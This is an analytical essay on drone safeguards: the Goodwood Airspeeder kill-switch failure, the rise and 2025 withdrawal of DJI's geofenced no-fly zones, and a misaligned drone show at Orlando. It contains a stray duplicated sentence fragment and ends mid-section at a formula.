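Even without the error, the drone would have had little time to return. When the link broke, 40 seconds remained of the two-minute design limit and 100 seconds of the three minutes in the test. From about 300 feet, it would have had to descend at an average of 7.5 feet per second to land within the design limit, or 3 feet per second to land within the tested time. The ATSB does not give the drone's normal rate of descent.

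The operator sent an "abort" command after about five minutes and only then noticed that the link was down. Switching to a second radio restored the connection, but the ground station did not let the operator send "abort" again. The operator had expected the ground station to keep sending the command until the aircraft acknowledged it. Eleven minutes after launch, the overheated wiring came unsoldered and the drone fell. Its battery had not run out, so a low-battery landing would not necessarily have started in time. A timer on the hover would have addressed the actual limit, provided the faulty command could not override it.

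The operator had loaded the latest autopilot software the day before. Lockheed Martin told the ATSB that it was testing and redesigning the software and reviewing its emergency responses in vertical flight.

Similar errors occur in open-source autopilots. *Avis* (Taylor, Chen and colleagues, 2021) analysed 215 bugs, selected from 394 bug reports for ArduPilot and PX4. Errors in handling sensor failures made up 20% of these bugs but 40% of the ones that caused crashes. The figures come from bug reports, so they do not show how often drones crash in this way. *Avis* also notes that developers often used default actions such as return-to-home, "assuming they can be executed effectively". In one simulated case, ArduPilot's motion sensors failed when the drone was landing and less than two metres from the ground. The software could have finished the landing, but it began to fly home using satellite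 altitude, which is too imprecise so close to the ground, and the drone crashed.

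## A kill switch that did not work: Goodwood 2019

The Alauda Airspeeder Mk II had no satellite receiver, so it could not return home on its own. If the pilot lost control, the only safeguard was a kill switch. On 4 July 2019, at Goodwood Aerodrome in the south of England, the pilot lost control about 65 seconds into a demonstration flight, and the kill switch had no effect. The aircraft climbed to about 8,000 feet, ran out of battery and fell into a wheat field 40 metres from occupied houses.

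The Goodwood aircraft was a 95 kg prototype, three metres long, for a racing aircraft that would eventually carry a person, rather than a consumer drone. Its maker, Alauda, was an Australian company with a chief executive, one permanent employee and several part-time students. The case is relevant because a kill switch is the last resort for drones of any size, and investigators were able to examine and test this one. The aircraft also resembled a hobby drone in how it was flown and built. The pilot used a hand-held transmitter, and the AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021) describes circuit boards with "hobbyist" components, exposed wiring and lumps of glue. Many ordinary drones on sale had better automatic safeguards.

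### Why the aircraft climbed

About 200 guests were watching, most from a roof terrace. At the end of the fourth pass, the pilot began a climbing left turn and the aircraft levelled off by itself. He told the colleague next to him, who tried the kill switch, but it did not work. The aircraft then climbed at about 2,000 feet per minute, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. The guests took cover indoors while the aerodrome warned air traffic control. The wind was light, so the aircraft came down only 875 metres from where it had taken off. In a stronger wind, it could well have drifted over Chichester, a city of about 27,000 people. It hit the ground with about 24,800 joules of energy, and according to a safety tool that the AAIB cites, a blunt object falling with 140 joules can kill.

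The AAIB concluded that the control link had failed. The software then held the last throttle setting and levelled the aircraft, as Alauda had designed it to. Together, these actions can make a quadcopter climb, although each sounds cautious on its own. A tilted quadcopter needs extra thrust to stay at the same height, because only part of its thrust points upwards. At a tilt of 30 degrees, it needs thrust of about 1.15 times its weight (1/cos 30°). If the software levels the aircraft without reducing the throttle, all of that thrust points upwards and the aircraft rises. The Goodwood aircraft was already climbing when the link failed, so it had even more excess thrust.

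Alauda preferred this behaviour to cutting the power because it kept the aircraft stable and gave the pilot a chance to regain the link. To get permission to fly, the company had to submit an Operating Safety Case explaining the risks and how it would control them. In it, Alauda wrote that without input the aircraft would "lose altitude gradually and crash land". This was true only once the battery had run down, which could take eight minutes. The climb was therefore a specification failure, regardless of what had broken the link.

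### Stopping on a signal or on silence

The ground half of the kill switch was a bare radio transmitter that hung from a laptop on a USB cable. To stop the aircraft, somebody had to type a command. A receiver on board would open a relay (an electrically operated switch) to cut power to the flight controller, and without its commands the motors would stop. The kill switch had its own battery and used a different frequency from the pilot's controls, so a problem with one radio link would not necessarily affect the other.

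But the relay was "normally closed", which means it let power through unless something opened it. A flat battery in the kill switch, a broken wire or a blocked signal would leave the motors running. The radio also worked in only one direction, so the aircraft could not report any of these faults to the laptop, and the crew would discover them only when they needed the switch.

Alauda had wired the relay this way so that a faulty kill switch would not bring down a healthy aircraft. The AAIB thought the opposite arrangement, a "normally open" relay, would have been safer over an empty display area. That relay needs power from the kill switch to keep the flight controller on, so the aircraft falls if the kill switch fails.

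This would deal with a flat battery, but not with a blocked signal, because a receiver can have power and still get no signal. To cover both, the ground station has to send a regular signal that means "keep flying", and the receiver has to cut the power when that signal stops. A standard for wireless machine controls from the standards body IEC (2017) lists separate clauses for the end of transmission and the loss of power in its table of contents. A regular signal would also have tested the radio link throughout the flight.

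The AAIB suggested another automatic stop, which would cut the motors as soon as the pilot's control link broke. The flight controller could already detect a broken link, since it was designed to hold the throttle when that happened. But if the flight controller had failed, which the investigators could not rule out, a stop command that depended on it might not have worked either. A separate receiver with its own relay would avoid this weakness.

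A receiver that cuts the power when it stops getting signals can crash an aircraft that was flying normally. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the transmitter sends ten signals a second and one in ten is lost at random. A receiver that cuts the power after three missed signals in a row would almost certainly crash the aircraft during an eight-minute flight. If it waited for ten missed signals, or one second, it would do so on only about one flight in two million. But real interference often comes in bursts. If a burst blocked the signal for more than a second on one flight in 100, even the receiver that waits for ten missed signals would crash the aircraft on those flights.

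A longer wait reduces the number of false stops but lets the aircraft travel further before it falls. The harm from a false stop depends on what is underneath. Alauda would have lost an aircraft if one had happened over an empty field, but a false stop over a street could kill someone, so hovering or flying home is usually a better first response for a consumer drone.

### The switch worked before the flight and after the crash

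The kill switch passed its pre-flight test. The crew also used it to cut the power while they handled the aircraft on the ground. After the crash, the AAIB found that the relay and a battery lead had come off the switch's circuit board. When investigators reattached them, the switch worked every time they tried it.

Neither result shows whether the switch was working in the air. The parts may have come off in the crash or earlier, and even an intact switch might not have received the signal. The day before the accident, the crew checked the pilot's radio link by carrying the electronics box to the edges of the flying area, and the signal never dropped below four bars out of five. But the box was outside the aircraft, whose aluminium frame might have blocked some of the signal, and the crew did not test the kill switch at a distance.

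The radio conditions were also new. In Australia, Alauda had always transmitted at one watt. At Goodwood the transmitter was set to a hundredth of that. UK rules did not allow airborne use of its frequency, which mobile phone networks could also use.

Damage from an earlier crash is another possible cause. On 3 July, a second Airspeeder had landed hard after a faulty battery connection cut its power. Alauda moved that aircraft's electronics box into the aircraft that flew the next day, without inspecting the control systems inside. The box held both the flight controller and the airborne half of the kill switch, so the hard landing could have damaged both, and separate batteries and frequencies would not have prevented that.

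The AAIB never established the cause. It thought the link had probably failed because of radio interference or a fault in the onboard controls, but there was no flight recorder to confirm either. The AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II Safety Recommendation Document*, which tracks responses to the investigation, attributes the kill switch's failure to a probable loss of signal, with more confidence than the 2021 investigation report supports.

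### About two seconds to react

Even a working kill switch would have had to act quickly, because an aircraft keeps moving forward as it falls. From a height *h*, the fall takes √(2*h*/*g*) seconds if air resistance is ignored, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. From the permitted height of 20 metres, that is 2.02 seconds. If the aircraft starts at the edge of a buffer of width *D* and flies straight across it at speed *v*, the time left to react is:

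*t* = *D*/*v* − √(2*h*/*g*)

The buffer between the display area and the guests was 45 metres wide, and the viewing platform was another 30 metres away.

| Speed | Where the figure comes from | Distance covered while falling | Time to react within the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 m/s | Limit in the flight permission | 22 m | 2.1 s |
| 16.7 m/s | Top display speed in the safety case | 34 m | 0.7 s |
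| 25 m/s | Highest estimated speed on the day | 50 m | None |

Alauda and the UK regulator, the CAA, had both calculated the 22 metres without allowing any time for people to react. European guidance published three months later considered a reaction time of two seconds, which would have used up nearly the whole allowance at 11 m/s.

Alauda's procedure needed much longer. If the pilot lost the signal, he was to repeat "DARK" over the radio while the spotters checked for people and moved them away. He would then try to reconnect by moving closer, and call "kill" only if that failed. A colleague would then type the command. On the day, he told his colleague at once, but the buffer was too small for the procedure.

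At 11 m/s, an automatic stop with a one-second timeout would have taken a total of 33 metres, which was within the buffer. At 25 m/s, the aircraft would have travelled about 75 metres, as far as the viewing platform. The pilot had no speed readout and had never measured his speed in practice. The AAIB later calculated from video that he averaged 12.9 m/s during the display, already above the limit.

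The boundaries were unreliable too. Alauda had drawn the display area on a 2015 Google Earth image, using the eastern edge of the runway as the side nearest the guests. In 2017 the aerodrome removed 15 metres from that side of the runway, so the boundary on the map was 15 metres closer to the guests than the edge the pilot could see. This error happened to be on the safe side, since a pilot who kept to the visible edge would have stayed further away. If the aerodrome had widened the runway on that side instead, keeping to the visible edge would have brought him closer to the guests than the map allowed.

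In practice, he crossed into the buffer on two of the four passes, and two fuel trucks were parked there.

### How the CAA approved the flight

Alauda applied to the CAA on 9 May for flights planned from 1 July. The CAA's technical review began on 19 June. A week later, its staff told Alauda that the proposal posed a "high safety risk" to the public and that the aircraft lacked return-to-home and geofencing. They responded mainly by restricting the flight. They lowered the height limit from the requested 400 feet to 67 feet and required Alauda to move the take-off point and stay farther from the guests.

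The CAA received the final safety case on 3 July and granted permission the same day, without having met Alauda or seen the aircraft. Its staff had asked Australia's aviation regulator, CASA, about earlier approvals, but CASA wanted Alauda's consent before releasing anything. The CAA then decided to rely on what Alauda had told it.

Several of Alauda's statements were untrue. The company wrote that the aircraft had passed CASA's airworthiness assessment "on the first submission". CASA told the AAIB that it had not specifically assessed the aircraft, although Alauda maintained that CASA staff had watched it fly and been free to examine it. The safety case also claimed "a large amount of built-in motor redundancy", but the aircraft was uncontrollable if one propeller stopped. Return-to-home was one of the listed responses to a flyaway, but the aircraft did not have that function.

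Alauda had also promised height and battery monitoring, a backup transmitter and a kill switch for every spotter. On the day, the monitoring was not fitted, the backup transmitter was in the workshop and there was only one kill switch.

The risk assessment listed 22 hazards and rated 16 of them potentially catastrophic. One was a failed radio link, which Alauda judged "improbable" and proposed to handle with the kill switch and other measures. Alauda did not consider what would happen if the kill switch failed as well.

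A careful reader of the safety case could have found some of the problems. It gave three different ranges for the radio (40 km, 10 km and 2 km) and two different maximum weights for the aircraft, and it contained no wiring diagrams. But only someone who inspected the aircraft could have seen that equipment was missing. Two CAA staff came to Goodwood on the day and asked to watch the pre-flight briefing. Alauda declined because time was short, and the CAA staff watched the flight with the guests.

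The permission was ambiguous about when its 11 m/s speed limit applied. The CAA had adapted the text from earlier permissions, and the limit appeared beneath a rule about flying within 30 metres of people. A pilot could read it as applying only within that distance, but the CAA meant it to apply throughout the display. The AAIB does not say that this wording caused the speeding.

Relying on the operator's word was also a problem after the accident. Alauda should have reported it within 72 hours but took 48 days. Its report stated that the crew had chosen not to use the kill switch because the aircraft was over the crowd. The chief pilot later confirmed that this was untrue, and nobody could establish who had written it.

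### What has changed since

The AAIB made 15 recommendations, 13 of them to the CAA. By January 2025 it had rated the responses to 11 as adequate, three as partially adequate and one as not adequate. Some of the adequate ratings are generous. For example, the AAIB asked the CAA to set a minimum standard for safety systems, but accepted improved guidance and a planned new risk assessment method instead. The guidance now also covers the pilot's reaction time.

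The one inadequate response concerned radio surveys. The AAIB wanted operators whose safety systems depend on a radio link to submit surveys for the CAA to review. The CAA advises operators to keep such records but does not require this review before flights begin. In December 2021 it had argued that the issue would rarely arise, because it was unlikely to accept another safety system that needed a radio signal to trigger it, and would accept only systems that fail safe or trigger themselves when the link breaks. This amounts to a preference for stopping when the signal is lost, at least for aircraft whose fallback is to stop.

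The CAA only partly accepted the recommendation to inspect every unfamiliar aircraft and watch a test flight before approving it. It agreed to do this for large, custom-built machines like the Airspeeder, but thought it could be impractical for others. It has since brought in outside assessors for more complex operations. *UK regulator appoints engineering consultancy AtkinsRéalis to certify drones* (Sampson, 2025) reports the first appointment, in April 2025. *Marshall approved by CAA as RAE(F) for UAS* (ADS, 2025) explains that applicants under the new method must provide independently assured evidence, though the CAA says on its own page for operators only that they "may need" an outside assessor. The assessors make recommendations to the CAA, which still makes the decision.

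Alauda stopped flying the Mk II immediately. It told the AAIB that it had hired experienced staff and was now analysing how individual parts could fail and what the effects would be. Alauda is still developing aircraft for racing. *DeLorean climbs skyward to race electric flying cars* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports that teams were due to begin racing Alauda-built aircraft in an international series in November 2026.

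## DJI's no-fly zones, from 2015 to their withdrawal in 2025

The Airspeeder flew without a geofence, although DJI had been building geofences into consumer drones since 2013. No regulator required this, so DJI decided for itself where its drones could not fly and how strictly its software enforced the limits, and it revised both decisions several times. In January 2025 it stopped enforcing its zones in the United States, four days after one of its drones hit a firefighting aircraft.

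### The White House crash

At about 3 a.m. on 26 January 2015, a man in downtown Washington lost control of a DJI quadcopter he had been flying in his apartment and outside his window. It climbed to about 100 feet and headed west. He phoned the friend who had lent it to him, but the friend could not help. The battery was nearly flat, so he expected the drone to come down somewhere on the National Mall, and he went to sleep. He woke to news of a drone crash on the White House grounds and reported himself to the Secret Service. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Attorney's Office Will Not Pursue Charges Against Man* (2015), a forensic analysis found that the drone was not under the direction of its controller when it crashed.

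DJI responded within two days. *Drone maker disables flights over Washington DC after White House crash* (Kedmey, 2015) reported that the company would disable its drones within 15.5 miles of downtown Washington, an area of about 750 square miles. DJI's press release, published by sUAS News as *DJI Announces Mandatory Firmware Update* (2015), describes the new zone as part of a planned extension that would also cover more than 10,000 airports and prevent flights across national borders.

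The new zone addressed where the drone had crashed more than why it had flown away. The apartment was well inside the zone, so the software might have kept the motors from starting. But a geofence depends on the drone's position, and a drone indoors often has no satellite signal to determine it. Once the drone was outside and no longer following its controller, a geofence that works by blocking the pilot's commands would not have stopped it.

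On 6 February, Engadget's *DJI's drone safety upgrade rolled back after 'flight behavior' issues* (2015) reported that DJI had paused the update because some drones had shown "unanticipated flight behavior". The Next Web (2015) reported that DJI publicly asked owners to go back from version 3.10 to 3.08. Owners who did so lost the new Washington zone, but they knew that something had changed.

### Zones that pilots could unlock

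In November 2015 DJI announced a more flexible system called Geospatial Environment Online (GEO). Leswing (2015), in *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore*, describes the two main additions. One was live data from a start-up called AirMap on temporary flight restrictions, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues for events such as wildfires, big stadium games and presidential visits. The other was a way for pilots with a good reason to lift some of the limits themselves. An airline, for example, might want to inspect its own aircraft with a drone at an airport.

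The NTSB names the four types of zone as warning, enhanced warning, authorization and restricted. Users could lift the limit in an authorization zone themselves, which DJI called self-unlocking, once DJI had verified their account by phone number or credit card. They could do this on DJI's website for up to three days at a time, or in the field with an internet connection. Temporary restrictions usually appeared as authorization zones. To fly in a restricted zone, users had to apply to DJI and wait for an employee to check the application.

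Self-unlocking could not stop a determined pilot. It worked better for pilots who did not know about a restriction, because they had to learn of it before they could unlock the zone. Verification presumably also made people more careful, since DJI could tell who had unlocked a zone. Some users bypassed the system by modifying their drones.

Wildfires were an early priority for the system, which DJI released in July 2016. The app was to update automatically with restrictions around fires so that firefighting aircraft could work without disruption. Brendan Schulman, the DJI policy head who had led the work, told DRONELIFE (2016) that the system would help customers "fly responsibly".

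### The collision off Staten Island

On the evening of 21 September 2017, a 58-year-old man launched a Phantom 4 from the Brooklyn shore. The NTSB reconstructed the flight from the logs on his tablet and from air traffic radar. The drone took off at 19:11:34, climbed to 292 feet and flew south-west towards Hoffman Island, off Staten Island.

Three minutes after the drone took off, two Army Black Hawk helicopters crossed in front of the pilot about a mile away. They were at 400 feet and roughly in line with the drone, which was half a mile farther out. The pilot later said he had not seen or heard them, and that helicopters flew in the area all the time. The helicopters continued along the Coney Island shore, then turned back towards their base in New Jersey. Meanwhile, the drone hovered near the island for about two minutes before moving on.

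At 19:19:15 the pilot pressed return-to-home, and the drone turned back towards Brooklyn. Thirty-six seconds later the app warned him that the battery had only enough charge for a direct flight home. The drone was near the limit of its radio range, and its data dropped out for nine seconds. The log ended at 19:20:17, just after the data returned.

The lead helicopter was at 274 feet when the drone appeared in front of it. The co-pilot reacted at once but had no time to avoid it. The drone dented a main rotor blade and cracked part of a window frame, and Army mechanics later found debris in the fan that cools the engine oil. The helicopter landed safely and nobody was hurt. The pilot in Brooklyn waited about 30 minutes for his drone, then assumed it had malfunctioned and fallen into the water. Five days later he bought a new one. He learned about the collision only when the NTSB contacted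 him, after tracing him through the serial number on a motor that had lodged in the helicopter.

Two temporary restrictions banned drones in the area that evening. One, for a meeting of the United Nations General Assembly, covered the whole flight. The other, to protect the president, covered everywhere within 30 nautical miles of Bedminster, New Jersey. The pilot launched about 650 metres outside that zone, but Hoffman Island was about 1.4 km inside it, so checking only the launch point would have missed the presidential restriction.

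The pilot did not know about either. He had about 100 hours of flying experience and had made 38 flights in the previous 30 days, but his only training was the tutorials in DJI's app. He told the NTSB that he relied on "the app" to know whether he could fly, and that it had given no warning that evening.

The app could not have warned him. In August, a fault had begun to stop some users from unlocking certain temporary restrictions themselves. After many complaints, DJI switched off the display and enforcement of all temporary restrictions until it could fix the fault, so that authorized pilots could keep working on disaster recovery, firefighting and air shows. It did not tell users, and it did not restore the function until October.

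The pilot might have had no warning even with the function on. His tablet could use wi-fi but not a mobile network, so it could not download restrictions at the shore. To get them, he would have had to go online earlier, while they were active. The NTSB thought it unlikely that he would have received them.

The NTSB named the pilot's decision to fly out of sight as the cause, and his incomplete knowledge of the rules and of safe practice as a contributing factor. It included DJI's decision in the factual account but not among the causes. It also stressed that relying on the app alone was not enough.

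This seems right about the cause. The pilot had to keep the drone in sight whether or not there was a temporary restriction, and on an earlier flight that evening he had flown it above 547 feet at a distance of 1.8 miles. But DJI told users that GEO gave them "real-time access to live information on temporary flight restrictions". This was false during August and September, and users could not have guessed it from the disclaimer that the system was only advisory.

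### What pilots could infer from an empty map

When an app is known to warn about restrictions, pilots treat the absence of a warning as information. How much information it carries depends on whether the warnings are working. Let *q* be the share of flights that would enter a temporary restriction, and *c* the share of those for which the app gives a warning. The probability that a flight without a warning is nevertheless in a restricted area is:

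*q*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *qc*)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one flight in 50 would enter a restricted area and that a working app warns the pilot on 95% of those flights. A pilot who sees no warning then has about a one in 1,000 chance of being in a restricted area. If the company switches the warnings off, the pilot sees the same screen, but the chance rises to one in 50.

Experience does not help pilots much in noticing a fault. With these numbers, and treating the flights as independent, a pilot with a working app has a 48% chance of seeing no warnings in 38 flights, so a month without warnings is only weak evidence that something is wrong. The same difficulty arose with the stored home point at Ballina.

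DJI could have done less harm to pilots who relied on the system for temporary restrictions. The fault was in the unlocking function, and the restriction data was apparently sound. The system already had zones that displayed a warning without limiting flight, so the obvious compromise was to turn the temporary restrictions into warnings until the repair was ready. Authorized pilots could have flown, and other pilots with an internet connection would still have seen the restriction. The NTSB does not report whether DJI considered this or whether it was technically possible. Even with only a message that temporary restrictions were unavailable, pilots would have known to check another source.

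An offline tablet could not have received a message from DJI, but the app could have checked the age of its data and displayed "temporary restrictions last updated 12 days ago" instead of an empty map. Like a kill switch that acts when its signal stops, this design makes missing data a reason for caution. The response should be milder, though, because an app that blocked flights without fresh data would ground every pilot in a place without reception, including search teams in the mountains.

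### The Palisades fire

On 9 January 2025 a man launched a drone from the top floor of a parking structure in Santa Monica to look at damage from the Palisades fire. He flew it at least 2,500 metres towards the fire and lost sight of it. The drone then hit a Super Scooper, a water-dropping aircraft that the government of Quebec had sent with two crew members. The Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025) gives this account from his plea agreement and adds that the FAA had banned drones near the fires at the time.

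The drone, a consumer DJI Mini 3 Pro, made a hole of about 3 by 6 inches in the left wing. AIN's *Drone Pilot Who Crashed LA Fire Bomber Sentenced* (2025) also reports internal structural damage, and Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025) reports that the aircraft was out of service for four days. The pilot pleaded guilty to unsafe operation of an unmanned aircraft. In September a judge sentenced him to two weeks in prison, a $9,500 fine and $147,000 in restitution, which covered the repairs and the rent Los Angeles County had paid for the grounded aircraft. Like the pilot in Brooklyn, he had not realised that his drone had hit an aircraft. His lawyer told the court he thought it had run out of power or hit a tree.

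It is not clear what the geofence did on this flight. The pilot's lawyers told ABC News that he had relied on it and that it had failed, according to *The drone pilot who took out an LA firefighting plane pleads guilty*. The Justice Department's summary of the plea agreement does not mention geofencing. In *DJI explains why it won't stop drones from flying*, Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, told Hollister that the company had put a self-unlocking zone over the fires. But a drone would have this zone only if its owner had downloaded the current restrictions. This pilot might not have done so, he might have unlocked the zone, or the feature might have failed as his lawyers claimed. DJI's withdrawal of its no-fly zones cannot have caused the collision, because it took effect four days later.

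Welsh defended letting pilots unlock the zone themselves instead of imposing a firm lock. He argued that a firm lock could have hampered firefighters, who also fly drones over fires, without stopping the sightseers. This would be true if firefighters were more likely than sightseers to have downloaded the restrictions. That is plausible, since professionals have more reason to keep their equipment up to date, but Welsh gave no figures.

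### The withdrawal

DJI (2025) announced the change as an update to its GEO system. From 13 January, its two main flight apps in the United States would use the FAA's airspace data instead of DJI's own. The former restricted zones became enhanced warning zones, where the app alerts the pilot but does not prevent the flight. DJI had made the same change in the UK, Belgium, Germany, France and some other European countries in January 2024, and in Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg that June. The remaining EU countries followed in January 2025. DJI wrote that it had planned the American change months earlier and had delayed it to make sure it worked.

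The company's reasons concern three separate problems: wrong or outdated data, legitimate pilots who could not take off, and confusion about who was responsible for keeping a drone out of restricted airspace. Solving one would not necessarily solve the others.

#### Wrong and outdated data

DJI had based its airport zones on an international standard for aerodromes, and they did not always match the FAA's maps. DJI wrote that this confused pilots about where they could fly. A drone might be locked where the FAA allowed flight, or unlocked where the FAA did not. Using the FAA's data is a good solution, but DJI could have kept enforcing the boundaries by having the software lock the motors inside the FAA's zones. DJI had improved its zones before without abandoning them. In 2018, when it was criticised over flights near airports, it announced more precise limits around them, AVweb reported.

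The new data also does not solve the problem of temporary restrictions, since the drone's software still has to download them. The old zones probably had gaps unrelated to temporary restrictions as well. DroneDJ describes a man who photographed defence installations at Cape Canaveral with a drone in early January 2025, before the withdrawal, and the geofence did not restrict his flights.

#### Legitimate pilots who could not take off

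Many pilots needed permission from both the FAA and DJI. Near airports, the FAA's automated system, LAANC, can approve a flight immediately. A pilot flying in one of DJI's restricted zones also had to apply to DJI. Welsh said that an employee looked at every application and that DJI tried to answer within an hour. He estimated that around half of the urban area of the United States is in controlled airspace, so the second application affected ordinary jobs such as roof surveys. A surveyor could receive the FAA's approval for a particular time and lose the job while waiting for DJI.

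The delay could be more serious for emergency services. *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance*, from the Colorado Center of Excellence for Advanced Technology Aerial Firefighting, includes a model letter that agencies can put on official letterhead to tell DJI they use certified pilots. DJI had a programme to make unlocking easier for such agencies, but Wayne Baker, who manages DJI's work with them, told Hollister that pilots still had trouble when they helped in another area or changed their login. He gave the example of a search for a missing autistic child in bad weather.

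When Hollister asked whether anyone had died or been injured because of a delay, Baker replied that DJI had no documented case, though one could "reasonably infer" that delays had reduced somebody's chances. The inference is fair because a search team loses time while it waits for a drone, but nobody can say how large the harm was.

t is a fair inference, since a search team that waits an hour for a drone has lost an hour, but nobody can say how large the harm was.

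The applications also show only part of what the locks did. Pilots who applied knew about the zone and usually had permission, so DJI's staff saw mostly legitimate requests. A pilot who did not know about the restriction would not have applied, and would have found that the motors did not start. A former member of a counter-drone team describes in Commercial UAV News how the team detected dozens of DJI drones in airspace it was protecting while their pilots switched them off and on again, apparently trying to work out what was wrong. This gave the police time to find and talk to the pilots before they took off.

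DJI could have kept the locks and tried to shorten the wait, for example by having software check for an FAA approval. It didn't discuss this option in either of its two posts about the withdrawal. What happened in 2017 suggests that the wait mattered for safety as well as convenience. That year, DJI switched off the temporary restrictions for everyone because they were blocking some people who were allowed to fly. A lock that stops too many legitimate users creates pressure to remove it, and removing it also ends the protection for people who never noticed it.

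#### Who keeps the drone out

The pilot was always formally responsible. The NTSB took this view in 2017, and the FAA still does. DJI pointed out that no regulator had made geofencing compulsory in more than a decade. Welsh compared a drone to a Cessna, which does not restrict where its pilot flies.

The comparison leaves out the training that a Cessna pilot needs. Welsh himself recalled that the first customers could buy a drone in a shop and be flying it within 30 minutes. Hollister objected that fences keep drivers out of military bases. Baker answered that the bases, not the car makers, put up those fences. This is a good argument about who should pay for protection, but a base cannot easily fence off the air above it. Welsh said DJI had considered keeping locks around the most sensitive places but decided against it on principle.

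DJI's descriptions of the system added to the confusion. In 2015 it promised that a drone would "by default, not fly into or take off in" sensitive locations. In 2025 it wrote that the system had "always been an educational" tool and not a means of enforcement, although the system could keep a drone's motors from starting, which pilots would have found hard to distinguish from enforcement.

Schulman, who had left DJI by then, was one of the critics. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) quotes his view that there was "substantial evidence" that geofencing had contributed to aviation safety. He was especially worried about pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. DJI answered that authorities could now find people who break the rules by using Remote ID, a signal that works like a licence plate. But drones under 250 grams, including the one that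 hit the Super Scooper, do not have to transmit it.

In 2018 Ryan Wallace and colleagues at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University tracked drones around Florida airports. AVweb quotes their conclusion that geofences did little to deter pilots "unless they impose operational restrictions". That supports critics of DJI's decision to replace restrictions with warnings. But AOPA's *Study finds drones flying into danger* notes that the sample was small and perhaps unrepresentative, and that the researchers could not tell whether the pilots knew about the danger.

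### Flights since the withdrawal

DJI wrote in January 2025 that Europe had seen "no evidence of increased risk" after a year without enforced zones, but it published no figures with the claim. American sighting counts do not show whether the withdrawal increased risk either. *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026) reports 601 sightings near airports from April to June 2026, up from 320 in the previous three months. Most of that rise is probably seasonal, because the same months of 2025 had 617. Both spring figures come from after the withdrawal, so comparing them cannot show its effect. Sighting reports also do not usually identify the drone's maker or establish whether the old software would have stopped the flight.

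The trend looks worse around wildfires. *Busy airspace* (Avitt, 2026), a US Forest Service article, reports that a record number of consumer drones were grounding firefighting aircraft. That number also depends on how many fires there are and how many drones are in use, and DJI never applied its firmest locks to temporary restrictions around fires. The same article supports DJI's point about legitimate users, because the Forest Service's own drone flights at fires and other incidents rose by 2,483% between 2019 and 2025.

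A California case illustrates how little a general warning may achieve. Broughton (2026), in *Criminal Complaint*, alleges that a man flew a DJI Mavic 3 Pro in restricted airspace near Levi's Stadium during an American football game in November 2025. Sensors recorded the drone at heights of up to about 2,300 feet, when the limit was 400. The man told FBI agents that before take-off he had pressed "agree" on a message advising him to obey federal and state laws. The complaint does not establish whether the app also displayed a warning about the stadium. The case also gives some support to DJI's argument about detection, since the sensors located the pilot and agents reached him about 15 minutes after the first detection, although by then the drone had already made a flight that a lock might have prevented.

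US policy has moved towards punishing pilots. In 2026 the FAA began requiring legal action when a drone flight violates airspace restrictions. By January 2026 DJI was also on the Covered List, which blocks US approval of new equipment on security grounds. According to ASIS International's *DJI Ban Ramifications in United States*, owners can keep flying drones that regulators had already approved. Any safeguard that depends on DJI's software will therefore matter for years to people who may no longer be able to buy a newer model.

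Some pilots may still be relying on geofences that DJI no longer enforces. In September 2025 a man flew a drone near a Homeland Security office in Oregon, inside a temporary flight restriction with a one-mile radius. His lawyer told the court that he had believed his Chinese-made drone would not operate in a restricted area (Haub, *Sentencing Letter*, 2025). A defence lawyer has an obvious reason to present the flight as an honest mistake, and the letter does not name the drone's maker. If it was a DJI, the man was still counting on the geofence almost eight months after the company announced that it would stop enforcing it.

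## Geofences set up in the wrong place: Orlando 2024 and Melbourne 2023

DJI set the coordinates of its no-fly zones centrally, but the crew of a drone show has to create a new geofence at every site and upload it to hundreds of drones, along with each drone's flight path. At a Christmas show in Orlando, Florida, in 2024, the crew entered the show's position incorrectly, which also moved the geofence closer to the audience. In Melbourne in 2023, the crew drew the geofence separately, but the wind was too strong for the drones and most of them ended up in the harbour. Both crews flew small professional quadcopters built for light shows.

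The operator at Orlando, Sky Elements, needs the FAA's permission to fly so many drones at once. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026), which covers one of the company's sites in Texas, describes the usual layout. The drones stay inside a flight area from take-off to landing. A soft geofence surrounds this area, and a drone that crosses it has to return home or land. A drone's motors cut out if it reaches the hard geofence farther out. The operator keeps an empty strip of ground between the hard geofence and the spectators. The strip has to be wide enough for a drone to fall into, allowing for its height and speed and for a tailwind.

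### The collisions at Lake Eola

On 21 December 2024, Sky Elements set out 500 drones, each weighing about a kilogram, on a small peninsula in Lake Eola. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, from January 2025, about five of the drones did not accept the launch data. The crew worked on the wi-fi and had all 500 on the network five minutes before the show. They then rebooted the fleet and removed two drones that still had faults.

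The drones did not rise in even layers as planned. As they lit up and moved to form the first picture, some collided. Many fell, and one flew towards the audience at speed. A drone hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, and FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports that he needed open-heart surgery.

The official explanation changed during the investigation. In the preliminary report, the NTSB wrote that the crew had not sent the file with the final flight paths and that the centre of the show was misaligned. FOX 35 Orlando's headline was *Missing flight path file led to loss of control*. The final report came out in September 2026, and WDBO's *NTSB* (2026) summarises it without mentioning the unsent file. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to centre the show over where the drones stood. The centre was about 5 metres off,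 so the software assigned drones to the wrong flight paths, and several crossed during take-off.

The 5-metre error made drones collide instead of just shifting the whole picture because the software has to match each drone on the ground to a starting point in the air. As an invented example, suppose the drones stand one metre apart and the software gives each one the nearest starting point. With the centre 5 metres off, most drones would get a point meant for a drone five rows away. The drones left over at one edge would have to cross the grid to reach the unused points at the other.

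The NTSB also found that when the crew corrected the centre, only 498 of the 500 drones received the update. The crew had removed two drones before the launch, but WDBO does not report whether these were the two that missed the update. If they were, they could not have caused a collision.

### How far seven degrees moves a show

The crew had also entered the show's heading incorrectly, which rotated the show by about 7 degrees. Rotation moves the outer parts of a show more than the parts near the pivot. A point at distance *r* from the pivot moves in a straight line by:

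*d* = 2*r* sin(*φ*/2)

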